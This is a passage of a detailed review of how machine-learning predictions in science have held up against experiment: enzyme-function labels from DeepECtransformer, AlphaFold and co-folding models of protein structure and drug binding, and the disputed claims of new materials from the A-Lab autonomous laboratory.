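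The audit accepted the prediction for YgfF and left the one for YjdM unresolved. YjdM showed the predicted activity in the test tube, but earlier work suggested that *E. coli* lacks this activity, and the gene is rarely near genes of the relevant pathway in other species. So of the three predictions that passed laboratory tests, one was right, one was wrong and one remains uncertain.

### Why unknown proteins get familiar labels

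DeepECtransformer can only assign EC numbers that are in its training data or its reference database, so it cannot correctly label a protein with a new function. It left 1,105 of the 1,569 unknown proteins unlabelled. But the training data consisted entirely of enzymes, so the network had no examples of proteins that should get no EC number. It labelled EutK, which forms part of the shell of a compartment inside the bacterium, as an enzyme that modifies RNA.

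The network can also overpredict labels that are common in its training data. Suppose it can't distinguish two functions by sequence, and 900 of 1,000 similar training examples carry label A. Choosing A every time is right 90% of the time, both in training and in a held-out test with the same mixture. Among unstudied proteins the mixture may be completely different, and always choosing A then produces repeated errors. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think this explains the spurious histidine kinases. In Kim and colleagues' own tests, the model did better on EC numbers with more training sequences (a rank correlation of 0.69).

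The audit team also estimated how much each amino acid had influenced the model's predictions. A few amino acids stood out in correct predictions, often at positions known to matter for the reaction, but hardly any did in wrong ones. This pattern would be expected if the model were defaulting to common labels when it erred. These profiles are averages over groups of proteins, so they don't show that the method could flag an individual error.

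Among the tested proteins, the model scored its incorrect prediction for YciO higher (0.91) than its correct prediction for YgfF (0.63). Two proteins are far too few to judge calibration, but de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues argue that function predictors should routinely report their uncertainty.

Other models have similar trouble with unfamiliar proteins. In *Functional profiling of the sequence stockpile*, Prabakaran and Bromberg tested prediction tools on pairs of proteins that probably share a function but are unlike any protein whose function is known. Most of the tools failed to detect the shared function, and deep learning methods also had difficulty.

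### How wrong labels spread

When researchers sequence a new genome, software compares each protein with labelled ones in a database and copies the label from one that is similar enough. Proteins from the next genome can then be matched against the new entry. If protein A has the wrong label, B can inherit it from A, and C from B, even if C barely resembles A. A model trained on the database then has three examples of the same mistake, and its predictions may add more, which is the feedback problem described earlier.

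Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often databases mislabeled proteins in 37 enzyme families whose functions were known in detail from experiments. In three databases that relied mainly on software, the average error rate ranged from 3% to more than 60% across groups of families. In Swiss-Prot, it was close to zero for most families. About 85% of the errors in the largest database they tracked were overpredictions, in which the label was more specific than the evidence allowed.

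The errors also accumulated. Schnoes and colleagues found essentially no wrong labels among the sequences submitted in 1993, but about 40% of the sequences submitted in 2005 were mislabeled. When they later rechecked 111 wrong entries, 96% still had the same label.

A more recent laboratory study also found a high rate of mislabelling. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, examined EC 1.1.3.15, a class of enzymes that oxidise small acids such as lactate. Of the class's 1,058 sequences in the enzyme database BRENDA, only 17 had experimental support or manual curation. Rembeza and Engqvist made 122 of the proteins and tested the 65 that were soluble. They concluded that at least 78% of the class was mislabelled. This percentage is partly an inference, because it extends the results to untested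 proteins with the same structural parts. Some of the inactive proteins may also have been labelled correctly but folded incorrectly.

Rembeza and Engqvist found that nearly 18% of sequences in all of BRENDA had neither similarity to any experimentally studied member of their class nor a matching arrangement of structural parts. This is a reason to check those entries, but the 18% is not an error rate, because unrelated proteins can evolve to catalyse the same reaction.

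Most of these errors came from copying labels between similar sequences and predate DeepECtransformer. Nobody seems to have traced one of its wrong predictions into UniProt. But Kim and colleagues also ran it on 128 million protein sequences from 70,600 genomes and offered the results as a resource, and other researchers have used the model in their own analyses. The 2025 study *A Data-Driven Approach to Enhance the Prediction of Bacteria–Metabolite Interactions* first checked the model's accuracy, which was 81% for the first part of the EC number and 67% for all four parts. The researchers considered this high enough to use the predicted numbers as input to a second model, which predicts what gut bacteria consume and produce.

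### The developers' position and where the models help

The developers of DeepECtransformer do not appear to have replied to the audit. In their 2023 paper, they wrote that the predictions need experimental confirmation and proposed using them as candidates for further review. Two of the developers also co-wrote the review *Enzyme functional classification using artificial intelligence* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which acknowledges that models of this type can predict only the labels in their training data and do worse on rare EC numbers. The review does not cite the audit, which had been available as a preprint since July 2024.

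De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues also consider the models useful for extending known functions to more members of a well-understood family, and they count 15 of the *E. coli* predictions as successes of this kind. In those cases, UniProt already described the function in words but lacked a complete EC number, which the model supplied.

The models can also help curators find existing mistakes. UniProt listed a protein from the alga *Botryococcus braunii* as a lactate dehydrogenase, but DeepECtransformer predicted that it was a malate dehydrogenase, and Kim and colleagues confirmed the prediction by experiment. The model's predictions differed from Swiss-Prot's annotations for 26,140 proteins. Swiss-Prot is reliable, so many of these differences are probably the model's errors, but curators can check these proteins far more easily than the whole database.

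Inexact predictions can still be useful for broad questions. *Predicting Functional Diversity Within Enzyme Families*, a recent review, describes predicted EC numbers as valuable for estimating what an unstudied organism or a whole community of microbes can metabolise, but too coarse to identify an enzyme's exact biological role.

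## Predicted protein structures used in place of measured ones

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the main public archive. For each new protein, the program gathers related sequences from other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are often in contact, which helps the program predict how the protein folds. The output is a file of atomic coordinates that looks much like the file for a measured structure and works in the same software. A public database now offers predictions for about 200 million sequences.

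Predicted protein structures are far more reliable than the predicted enzyme functions in the previous section. In CASP, a blind prediction contest, assessors considered AlphaFold's accuracy competitive with that of the best experiments. Its errors matter most to people who rely on fine detail, such as drug designers, who usually count a predicted drug position as correct only if it is within 2 ångströms (Å; 1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre) of the measured one.

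AlphaFold gives each residue (amino acid in the chain) a confidence score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, short for "predicted local distance difference test". The test, LDDT, compares the distances between nearby atoms in a prediction with the same distances in a measured structure. pLDDT is the model's estimate of how well the residue would score on that test. Scores above 90 count as very high confidence, and 70 is the usual cut-off for a usable prediction. In *E. coli*, 73% of residues score above 90, compared with 36% in human proteins, where 42% score below 70.

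### Errors at each level of confidence

Researchers usually judge a prediction by comparing it with the PDB entry for the same protein, but that entry is itself partly an interpretation. X-ray crystallography produces a map of electron density, and a researcher builds a model of the protein to fit it. Where the map is blurred, the deposited model may be wrong, and some scientists had suggested that AlphaFold's predictions might be more accurate. Comparing the two models can't show which is more accurate. The map is a fairer standard because it is closer to the raw data.

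Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions for 102 crystal structures with maps computed without any information from the deposited models. They used AlphaFold predictions to help produce the maps, so any remaining bias should have favoured AlphaFold, but the deposited models matched the maps better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions. Some of the gap arose because whole sections of the protein were bent or shifted in the predictions. When the researchers warped each prediction to remove these large-scale differences, the average correlation rose only to 0.67.

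They also measured how far the central carbon atom of each residue was from its position in the deposited model:

| pLDDT | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The last row shows how much a protein's measured structure varies when its molecules pack together differently in the crystal. Even the most confident predictions differed from experiment by about twice that much.

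The low-confidence figures are less precise than the others because only 2% of the residues in the sample scored below 70, while 86% scored above 90. The sample was also probably easier to predict than average, because its median error per protein was 1.0 Å, compared with 2.3 Å in DeepMind's test on a large set of recent structures.

These results are compatible with pLDDT being well calibrated. DeepMind had found that it was equally likely to be too high or too low and had a correlation of 0.76 with the true LDDT, but LDDT only measures local accuracy. Terwilliger and colleagues found that predicted distances between neighbouring atoms were typically off by about 0.1 Å, while those between atoms about 50 Å apart were off by 0.7 Å. A residue can therefore fit its surroundings almost perfectly and still be in the wrong place if the whole section of the protein is tilted.

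The side chains, which stick out from the protein's backbone and make much of the contact with other molecules, also had errors. Among residues scoring at least 70, 20% of side chains differed clearly from the deposited model. The prediction was clearly incompatible with the map for 7% of all side chains. The corresponding figures for two crystals of the same protein were 6% and 2%.

Terwilliger and colleagues also checked 733 residues that the original publications had mentioned by name, which usually means they matter to the protein's function. Again, 7% were incompatible with the map, so the errors were not limited to unimportant residues.

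### What pLDDT leaves out

AlphaFold 2 does not account for ligands (molecules that bind to the protein), metal ions, chemical modifications or conditions such as temperature. It also normally predicts a single shape, although many proteins switch between several. A pocket with a score of 95 may therefore differ from its predicted shape when a drug is bound to it.

A low score is ambiguous in another way. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (Williams, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took predictions for the full set of human proteins and sorted the regions scoring below 70 by whether the residues were packed against other parts of the protein, as in real folded proteins, and whether the backbone had physically plausible angles and bonds.

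Regions that passed both checks, called near-predictive, can be almost correct. For two parts of a protein complex that helps start protein synthesis, low-scoring predictions closely matched the measured structures. This is encouraging, but only 35 of the 551 predictions with a long near-predictive stretch could be compared with a measured structure that covered much of the low-scoring region.

At the other extreme, AlphaFold produces wide, looping coils that touch almost nothing and have impossible geometry. Williams and colleagues call these "barbed wire" and suspect that AlphaFold effectively made no prediction there. The coordinates are meaningless, but the coils suggest that the region is disordered (has no fixed shape). Biologists have used such predictions of disorder, for example to study phosphorylation, a common chemical modification of proteins.

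"Pseudostructure" falls between these extremes, with plausible geometry but little packing. It can easily mislead people because the AlphaFold database's viewer often draws it as ribbons, the usual symbol for well-formed structure. A cut-off at 50 removes most of the barbed wire, but no cut-off separates pseudostructure from the near-predictive regions.

### Predicting how a drug binds

Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. In docking, a program tries a molecule in many positions and orientations, called poses, and scores how well each one fits. Docking normally requires a measured structure of the protein. Many drug targets don't have one, so AlphaFold's predictions are an obvious substitute.

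In one of the first tests, *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?* examined G-protein-coupled receptors, the largest class of drug targets. AlphaFold 2 predicted their binding pockets much more accurately than older methods that model a protein on a relative whose structure is known. Its errors were nearly as small as the differences between measured structures of the same receptor with different ligands. But docking into the AlphaFold models predicted binding poses not significantly more accurately than docking into the older models, and much less accurately than docking into measured structures.

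Newer models, including AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix, predict the protein and its ligand together, without a separate docking step. This is called co-folding. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of ligands within 2 Å of the measured pose on PoseBusters, a standard benchmark, and 93.2% when given the pocket's location. AutoDock Vina, a widely used docking program, reaches about 60% when given the pocket's location.

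However, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, found that 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters closely resemble an example in the models' training data. They built a larger benchmark, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 protein–ligand complexes published after the training data ended. Newer complexes can still resemble older ones, so they also measured how similar each complex was to its nearest training example. Their measure multiplies the overlap between the two pockets by the overlap between the two ligand poses, so a complex counts as similar to a training example only if a similar ligand sits in a similar way in a similar pocket.

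All four models were less accurate on complexes less similar to their training data. For the least similar complexes, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports success rates of 29% for AlphaFold 3, 28% for ESMFold2, 21% for Protenix and 16% for OpenDDE. That group has only 90 ligands, so each rate has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 9 percentage points, and the ranking of the models is unreliable. Runs N' Poses also normally uses a stricter definition of success than PoseBusters, which accounts for part of the drop from 80%.

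Škrinjar and colleagues have good evidence that the unfamiliar complexes weren't simply harder. When they gave a conventional docking program the measured shape of each protein, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. They also found that simply copying the ligand's pose from the most similar training example came close to matching AlphaFold 3 on familiar complexes, especially when they judged success by the 2 Å limit alone. They conclude that the models largely memorise poses.

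The models usually found the right pocket and predicted its shape fairly well. Their main errors were in placing unfamiliar ligands inside it. They did better with ligands that appear in many different proteins in the PDB, such as the helper molecules that many enzymes use, which suggests that more varied data would help. Adding recent structures alone may not be enough, since Boltz-2 had nearly two more years of training data than Boltz-1 but was no better on unfamiliar complexes. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, Walters notes the same weakness in two newer models, Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3.

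### Binding sites altered to prevent binding

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested for memorisation by damaging the pocket. They began with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP, and changed all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP. They made three versions, replacing the residues with glycine, which has practically no side chain, with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket, or with residues of very different size and polarity from the originals. For each version they also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

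| Change to the pocket | Probability of binding in simulation | Predictions of four co-folding models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All place ATP in the pocket |
| All glycine | 42% | All keep it there |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Two keep it fully inside; the others shift it but stay near the pocket |
| Dissimilar residues | 0% | All keep it there |

The glycine test is weaker evidence than it appears, because the simulations suggest that ATP would often still bind. The other two tests are much more convincing. Several of the predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

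The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP. Masters and colleagues repeated the test with the enzyme MEK1 and an inhibitor, a pair that was not in the training data, and three of the four models again barely moved the ligand. They then altered the binding pockets of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, the model placed 78% of the ligands correctly in the intact proteins. After the alterations, it still put 42–52% of them in the original position.

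A likely reason is that changing 11 residues hardly affects the results of the search for related sequences, so the model receives almost the same evolutionary information as before. The test is somewhat artificial, because chemists would not design a drug for a pocket filled with phenylalanine. However, a single mutation that makes a tumour resistant to a drug would change the search results even less.

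The models did respond to some changes in the ligand. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which progressively weakens its binding to an enzyme. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of its pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, which the researchers consider the expected response. But in the researchers' own simulations, glucose with one added methyl group still had an 81% probability of being bound, and the probability fell to 6% only with the second. Chai-1 may therefore have been right about the trend but moved the sugar out too early.

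### Confidence and agreement between predictions

Co-folding models start from random noise, so running one repeatedly gives different poses. Users typically generate 25 and keep the one with the highest confidence. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this practice for seven models on the Runs N' Poses benchmark. The highest-confidence pose was correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a randomly chosen pose. For about three-quarters of the complexes, the 25 poses were either all correct or all incorrect, so it made no difference which one was chosen.

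Confidence is somewhat more useful for deciding which complexes to trust. If one complex is predicted correctly and another incorrectly, the correct prediction has the higher confidence about 76% of the time. But the confidence scale differs between models. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the best cut-off for separating correct from incorrect predictions was 0.75 for Chai-1 and 0.99 for Protenix.

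Broster and colleagues got better results by ignoring the confidence score and measuring how closely the 25 poses agreed. For each pose, they took the distances d to its three nearest neighbours and counted any distance above 2 Å as 2 Å. Their score is

S = 1 − average of min(d, 2 Å) / 2 Å

S is 0.75 if every pose is 0.5 Å from its three nearest neighbours, and 0 if no two poses are within 2 Å of each other. In the same kind of comparison, the correct prediction had the higher score about 87% of the time.

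The score takes little compute and needs no measured structure, but it isn't independent validation, because all 25 poses come from one model trained on one set of data. A model that has memorised a pose can predict it all 25 times for a protein where that pose is wrong.

### Overlap in tests of binding strength

Drug designers also want to know a molecule's affinity, or how tightly it binds. Researchers train scoring functions to predict affinity from the structure of a complex, and the same kind of leakage can inflate these functions' test scores. Suppose that known ligands of protein A bind tightly and known ligands of protein B bind weakly, and that a random split puts some of each in both the training and test sets. A model could then score well by recognising the protein and predicting the usual affinity of its ligands. Such a model would be useless for choosing between two new molecules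 for A, and it would have no basis for predicting affinity for an unfamiliar protein C.

The remedy is to keep whole proteins and their close relatives out of the training data. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) evaluates scoring functions this way. But even a rule that looks strict can miss close relatives. For co-folding, Škrinjar and colleagues found that the common limit of 40% sequence identity leaves in the test set many proteins with the same fold, pocket and binding mode as a training example.

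### A prospective test of predicted structures

The strongest evidence that predicted structures can be good enough for drug discovery comes from *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery* (Lyu, Kapolka and colleagues, 2024). The study used two human receptors, σ2 and 5-HT2A. The second is a serotonin receptor targeted by antidepressants and psychedelics. AlphaFold's predictions for both were released before the experimental structures, which reduces the risk that the model copied them.

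The team docked 490 million molecules into each structure of σ2 and more than 1.6 billion into each structure of 5-HT2A. They then had several hundred high-ranking molecules made and tested. A molecule counted as a hit if it displaced more than half of a radioactive ligand known to bind the receptor.

| Receptor | Structure | Molecules tested | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 | Measured | 138 | 70 | 51% |
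| σ2 | AlphaFold 2 | 119 | 64 | 54% |
| 5-HT2A | Measured | 223 | 51 | 23% |
| 5-HT2A | AlphaFold 2 | 161 | 42 | 26% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but the samples are too small to show that the structures are exactly equivalent. For σ2, the data are compatible with anything from a 9-point disadvantage for AlphaFold to a 15-point advantage.

The strength of binding was also similar. For σ2, the measured structure yielded six binders below 5 nanomolar and the AlphaFold model yielded two (a lower concentration means tighter binding). For 5-HT2A, the three strongest binders all came from the AlphaFold model.

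Before this prospective test, Lyu and colleagues ran the usual retrospective one, in which a program must distinguish known ligands from decoys. The AlphaFold models did clearly worse than the measured structures for both receptors. Someone who had seen only those results would probably have rejected the predicted structures.

### What reconciles the results

The memorisation findings and the docking study concern different uses of machine learning. Lyu and colleagues took only the protein's shape from AlphaFold 2, which had no information about ligands. A conventional program, with no learned ligand poses to repeat, then placed the molecules using physical forces such as electrostatic attraction. The failures on unfamiliar ligands and damaged pockets are therefore not evidence against docking into predicted structures. Nor do Lyu's hit rates show that co-folding works on unfamiliar complexes.

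Lyu and colleagues explain the conflict between the retrospective and prospective docking results by arguing that retrospective tests favour measured structures. A pocket adapts to the ligand bound in it during measurement, and chemists then use that structure to look for more ligands. When the team docked the same library into the AlphaFold model of σ2, all 138 molecules chosen with the measured structure ranked outside the top 300,000. Yet the AlphaFold model led to about as many hits, and almost none of them shared a core structure with the earlier hits.

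On this view, some of AlphaFold's apparent errors are real shapes the protein adopts at other times. Lyu and colleagues tested this by measuring the structure of 5-HT2A with one of the new molecules in its pocket. The molecule was within 1.6 Å of its predicted pose. One residue that had seemed misplaced in the AlphaFold model was closer to its AlphaFold position than to its position in the earlier measured structure. A second residue did not match AlphaFold's prediction, but it was too far from the molecule to matter much.

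This probably explains only part of the conflict. The measured structures in the earlier study of G-protein-coupled receptors did not contain the ligands being docked, but they still gave much better poses than AlphaFold's structures.

The rest may come from the tests' different criteria for success. A retrospective pose test requires the right position for every ligand. A screen, like the candidate lists discussed earlier, can succeed despite many wrong entries because the laboratory tests them. A chemist trying to improve one promising molecule by adding an atom or two has no other candidates to fall back on, and a misplaced side chain could misdirect months of work.

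The choice of proteins also helped. Lyu and colleagues picked two receptors whose predicted pockets looked open enough to hold a ligand. They judged others unsuitable, including MRGPRX4, whose predicted pocket had partly collapsed. The average pLDDT around that pocket was 87, compared with 95 for both receptors in the study. This difference suggests that pLDDT could help identify usable pockets, but three proteins are too few to set a threshold. Lyu and colleagues also used known ligands to guide the docking, and a poorly studied protein might not have any.

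A screen for drugs acting on another receptor, TAAR1, shows how useful such knowledge can be. *AlphaFold accelerated discovery of psychotropic agonists targeting the trace amine–associated receptor 1* reported a hit rate of 60% with AlphaFold models, more than double the rate with a model based on a related protein. Another team later had a lower hit rate when it docked molecules into a measured structure of TAAR1. But as that team points out in *Structure based discovery of antipsychotic-like TAAR1 agonists*, the AlphaFold screen had started from many predicted shapes and kept those that best separated known ligands from decoys. Mitjavila-Domènech, Díaz-Holguín and colleagues (2026), in *Improving AlphaFold2 Performance in Virtual Screens Targeting GPCRs*, take a related approach, making AlphaFold 2 produce a range of pocket shapes.

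Co-folding has also done well in a prospective test on a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* found that three co-folding models put 90–92% of 489 ligands in the right part of the pocket, compared with 80% for docking. This is a looser standard than the 2 Å limit. All the ligands also bind the same protein, so the test doesn't show how the models would do with unfamiliar pockets. The study's reviewers concluded that co-folding was better at predicting poses and docking was better at choosing which molecules to test. They also noted that co-folding missed rare changes in the protein's shape.

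*Assessing State-Specific Accuracy of Cofolding Models for Kinases and GPCRs* found the same weakness in other proteins. The models often placed a ligand accurately but got the protein's overall state wrong. For many receptors, that state determines whether a drug activates or blocks them.

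## New materials reported by an autonomous laboratory

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2023) reported that robots at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. The laboratory, called A-Lab, used learned models to plan its experiments and to identify what each one had produced. It had 58 targets, so the reported success rate was 71%. Chemists who re-examined the X-ray data concluded that none of the compounds was new. In 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues lowered the count to 36 of 57 and said they had not meant that the compounds were new to science. The two sides still disagree about how many of the predicted compounds A-Lab made.

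A-Lab measured every sample, unlike the cases in the previous sections, where a model's prediction took the place of a measurement. The dispute is about how A-Lab's software and operators interpreted the measurements.

### From computed targets to powders

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal properties. A compound counts as stable there if no combination of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower calculated energy. According to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the corrected and retitled version of the paper, the team selected compounds that were stable or very nearly so, and that the database labelled "theoretical" because the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of known structures, had no entry for them. They also checked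 the targets against a similar database from Google DeepMind. Removing compounds that would react with air left 146 candidates, and the team chose those whose ingredients were easy to get.

For each target, a model trained on published synthesis procedures looked for similar known compounds and proposed up to five sets of starting powders. A second model proposed a temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. If less than half of the product was the target, another algorithm used the results so far to propose a new recipe.

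This last step worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first recipes produced two simpler phosphates that had little tendency to react further, because turning them into the target would release only 8 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate compound, which releases 77 meV per atom when it turns into the target, and the yield rose to 75%.

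Szymanski and colleagues attribute three of the 17 failures to errors in the calculated energies. For example, the calculations make LaMnO₃, a well-known compound, look highly unstable, which probably made a competing compound look stable when it isn't.

### How A-Lab identified its products

X-rays scatter strongly from a powder only at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. The peaks' positions depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which elements occupy which sites. A-Lab's neural network compared each measured pattern with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds made of the same elements. A second learned program then checked the result by Rietveld refinement.

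In Rietveld refinement, a researcher starts with a list of compounds that might be in the sample and calculates the diffraction pattern they would produce. The researcher then adjusts quantities such as the spacing of the atoms and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This finds the best fit for the listed compounds, but it can't show whether a compound missing from the list would have fitted better.

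Szymanski and colleagues trained the program that did this for A-Lab on only eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, according to the paper's supplement. The program decided which quantities to adjust and when, a skill that may carry over between compounds better than recognising them would. But Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, told Chemistry World (2024) that the refinements were at "completely novice human level".

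### Ordered and disordered crystals

Much of the dispute is about crystal disorder. On a chessboard with a metal atom on every square, the arrangement is ordered if magnesium atoms fill the white squares and nickel atoms fill the black ones. It is disordered if the same atoms are scattered at random over the squares, and crystallographers then say that the two elements share a site. Both arrangements have the same composition and the same positions that atoms can occupy.

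Disorder is very common in real materials. Ordinary salt and potassium chloride, for instance, can form a solid solution, a crystal in which sodium and potassium share sites in varying proportions. But standard energy calculations need a whole atom on every site, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures. It can list an ordered compound as "theoretical" even though chemists have known the disordered version for decades.

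X-ray diffraction can often distinguish an ordered structure from a disordered one, because ordering adds peaks to the pattern or changes the heights of existing ones. But if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the difference can be too small to detect.

### The critique

Palgrave raised objections on social media soon after the paper came out, and Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton University, joined him for a fuller analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 compounds, the 41 from A-Lab's autonomous run and two that needed human help. The original paper had classed 36 of them as full successes and seven as partial ones. Among the 36, Leeman and colleagues found four kinds of error:

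| Error | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The fit to the X-ray pattern is too poor to be evidence of anything | 18 |
| The structure fitted to the data is not the one that was predicted | 8 |
| There is no evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one error. Ba₂ZrSnO₆, for example, had the first three. Its published fit left several clear peaks unexplained, and Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with two unreacted starting materials and two known compounds.

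Only CaFe₂P₂O₉ was free of the errors, and it wasn't new either. Mineralogists described it as a natural mineral in 2023, although their paper appeared after Szymanski and colleagues had submitted theirs.

Mg₃NiO₄ illustrates the argument about disorder. A-Lab failed to make it, but the researchers reported success after regrinding and reheating the sample by hand. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel occupy separate sites, which would produce extra peaks, including one near 21.1°. The measured pattern has no such peak. Szymanski and colleagues had themselves fitted the data with a different structure, in which magnesium and nickel share sites at random.

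Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are known to form a solid solution in any proportion. As nickel replaces magnesium, the crystal's repeating unit shrinks from 4.214 Å in pure magnesium oxide to 4.1718 Å in pure nickel oxide. In the A-Lab sample it was 4.20311 Å. If the shrinkage is proportional to the amount of nickel, then nickel's share of the metal atoms is

x = (4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

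In Mg₃NiO₄, nickel's share of the metal atoms is 0.25, so the sample was almost certainly the ordinary solid solution, with the same composition as the starting powders. The supplement to the corrected paper cites a 1992 study of this series. Both sides seem to agree on what the sample was, but they differ on whether it counts as the predicted compound.

Other cases are harder to settle. The predicted compound Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ is an ordered version of a material described in 1986. Tin and antimony differ by one electron, so the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues fitted the data with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide. Their fit doesn't rule out the ordered version, but it means there is no evidence for it. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would have settled the question lies at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

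Leeman and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. They accepted only three of the 58 targets as correctly made, and all three had been reported before, which left no new materials.

Their analysis also has limits, because they had to recover the X-ray data by digitising published graphs and did not refit all 43 patterns. They acknowledge that their fits could be improved and that chemists might still make some of the ordered compounds by other methods.

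### Why a good fit to the target was not enough

Leeman and colleagues blame a strategy of looking only for confirmation. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 samples, two elements mix at random in 900 and form the predicted ordered compound in the other 100. Suppose the two versions have such similar X-ray patterns that the ordered model fits 95% of the samples of each kind. It will then fit 95 ordered samples and 855 disordered ones. Of the 950 samples with a good fit, 10% are ordered, the same share as before the X-ray data were considered. The test-tube experiment on the protein YciO had a similar weakness, since a protein with a different main function would also be expected to show weak activity.

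An ordered structure may fit the data slightly better than its disordered version even when it is wrong, because it usually has lower symmetry and therefore more parameters to adjust. Overall measures of fit can also hardly change when a small predicted peak is missing from the data, even though its absence can be enough to refute the predicted ordering. A-Lab's refinement program had been trained to improve a score of this kind.

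A-Lab may also have lacked the right structures to compare with its products. Szymanski and colleagues gave it no earlier experimental reports of its targets, so if the product was the known disordered version, the ordered target may have been the closest match available. When a fit was poor and the researchers suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target and counted a match as a success. This was a sensible way to identify the sample, but it meant that they could change the prediction after seeing the data and then count the known compound as confirming it.

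To avoid this, Leeman and colleagues recommend fitting every known compound that could plausibly have formed, and claiming a new one only if it explains the data better.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, answered Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. He wrote that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also presented new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. Such evidence helps establish composition, but it doesn't show whether a compound is ordered or disordered, because both forms contain the same ingredients.

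The formal correction followed in 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, wrote that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the results. The reanalysis upheld 36 of the 40 and found the other four inconclusive, for a success rate of 63%. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues had tallied.)

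The new analysis was closer to what the critics had asked for. Szymanski and colleagues looked for known compounds that could explain each pattern and compared their fit with the target's. They report that none of the 36 successes could be fitted satisfactorily without the target, although many samples also contained large amounts of other products. However, the corrected paper counts a partially disordered version of a target as the target. The comparison can therefore show that a sample contains the right framework of atoms, but a known disordered compound can still be counted as the target.

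The claim of novelty changed more than the success rate. The original paper stated that, to the best of the authors' knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports. The corrected supplement covers 42 compounds that A-Lab or its operators had reported making, including the four inconclusive ones. It lists earlier reports of the same or related materials for 38 of them. In PubMed Central's copy of the corrected article, the summary still credits A-Lab with "41 novel compounds".

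### What remains disputed

The main disagreement is whether making a disordered version of a material counts as making the ordered one that was predicted. Leeman and colleagues say it doesn't, because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Szymanski and colleagues reply that standard calculations can't represent sites shared by different elements, so an ordered structure often has to stand in for a disordered one.

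The looser standard is reasonable for judging whether a robot can make a powder with the intended composition and framework. It is much less suitable for judging whether the database predicted a new material, because in many of these cases only the ordering distinguished the prediction from a known material.

There is also a factual disagreement about the compounds with poor fits. Leeman and colleagues argued that the data for at least 40 of the 43 compounds could be read as showing that A-Lab had not made the predicted material. The later correction included new fits, and the critics do not appear to have published a response.

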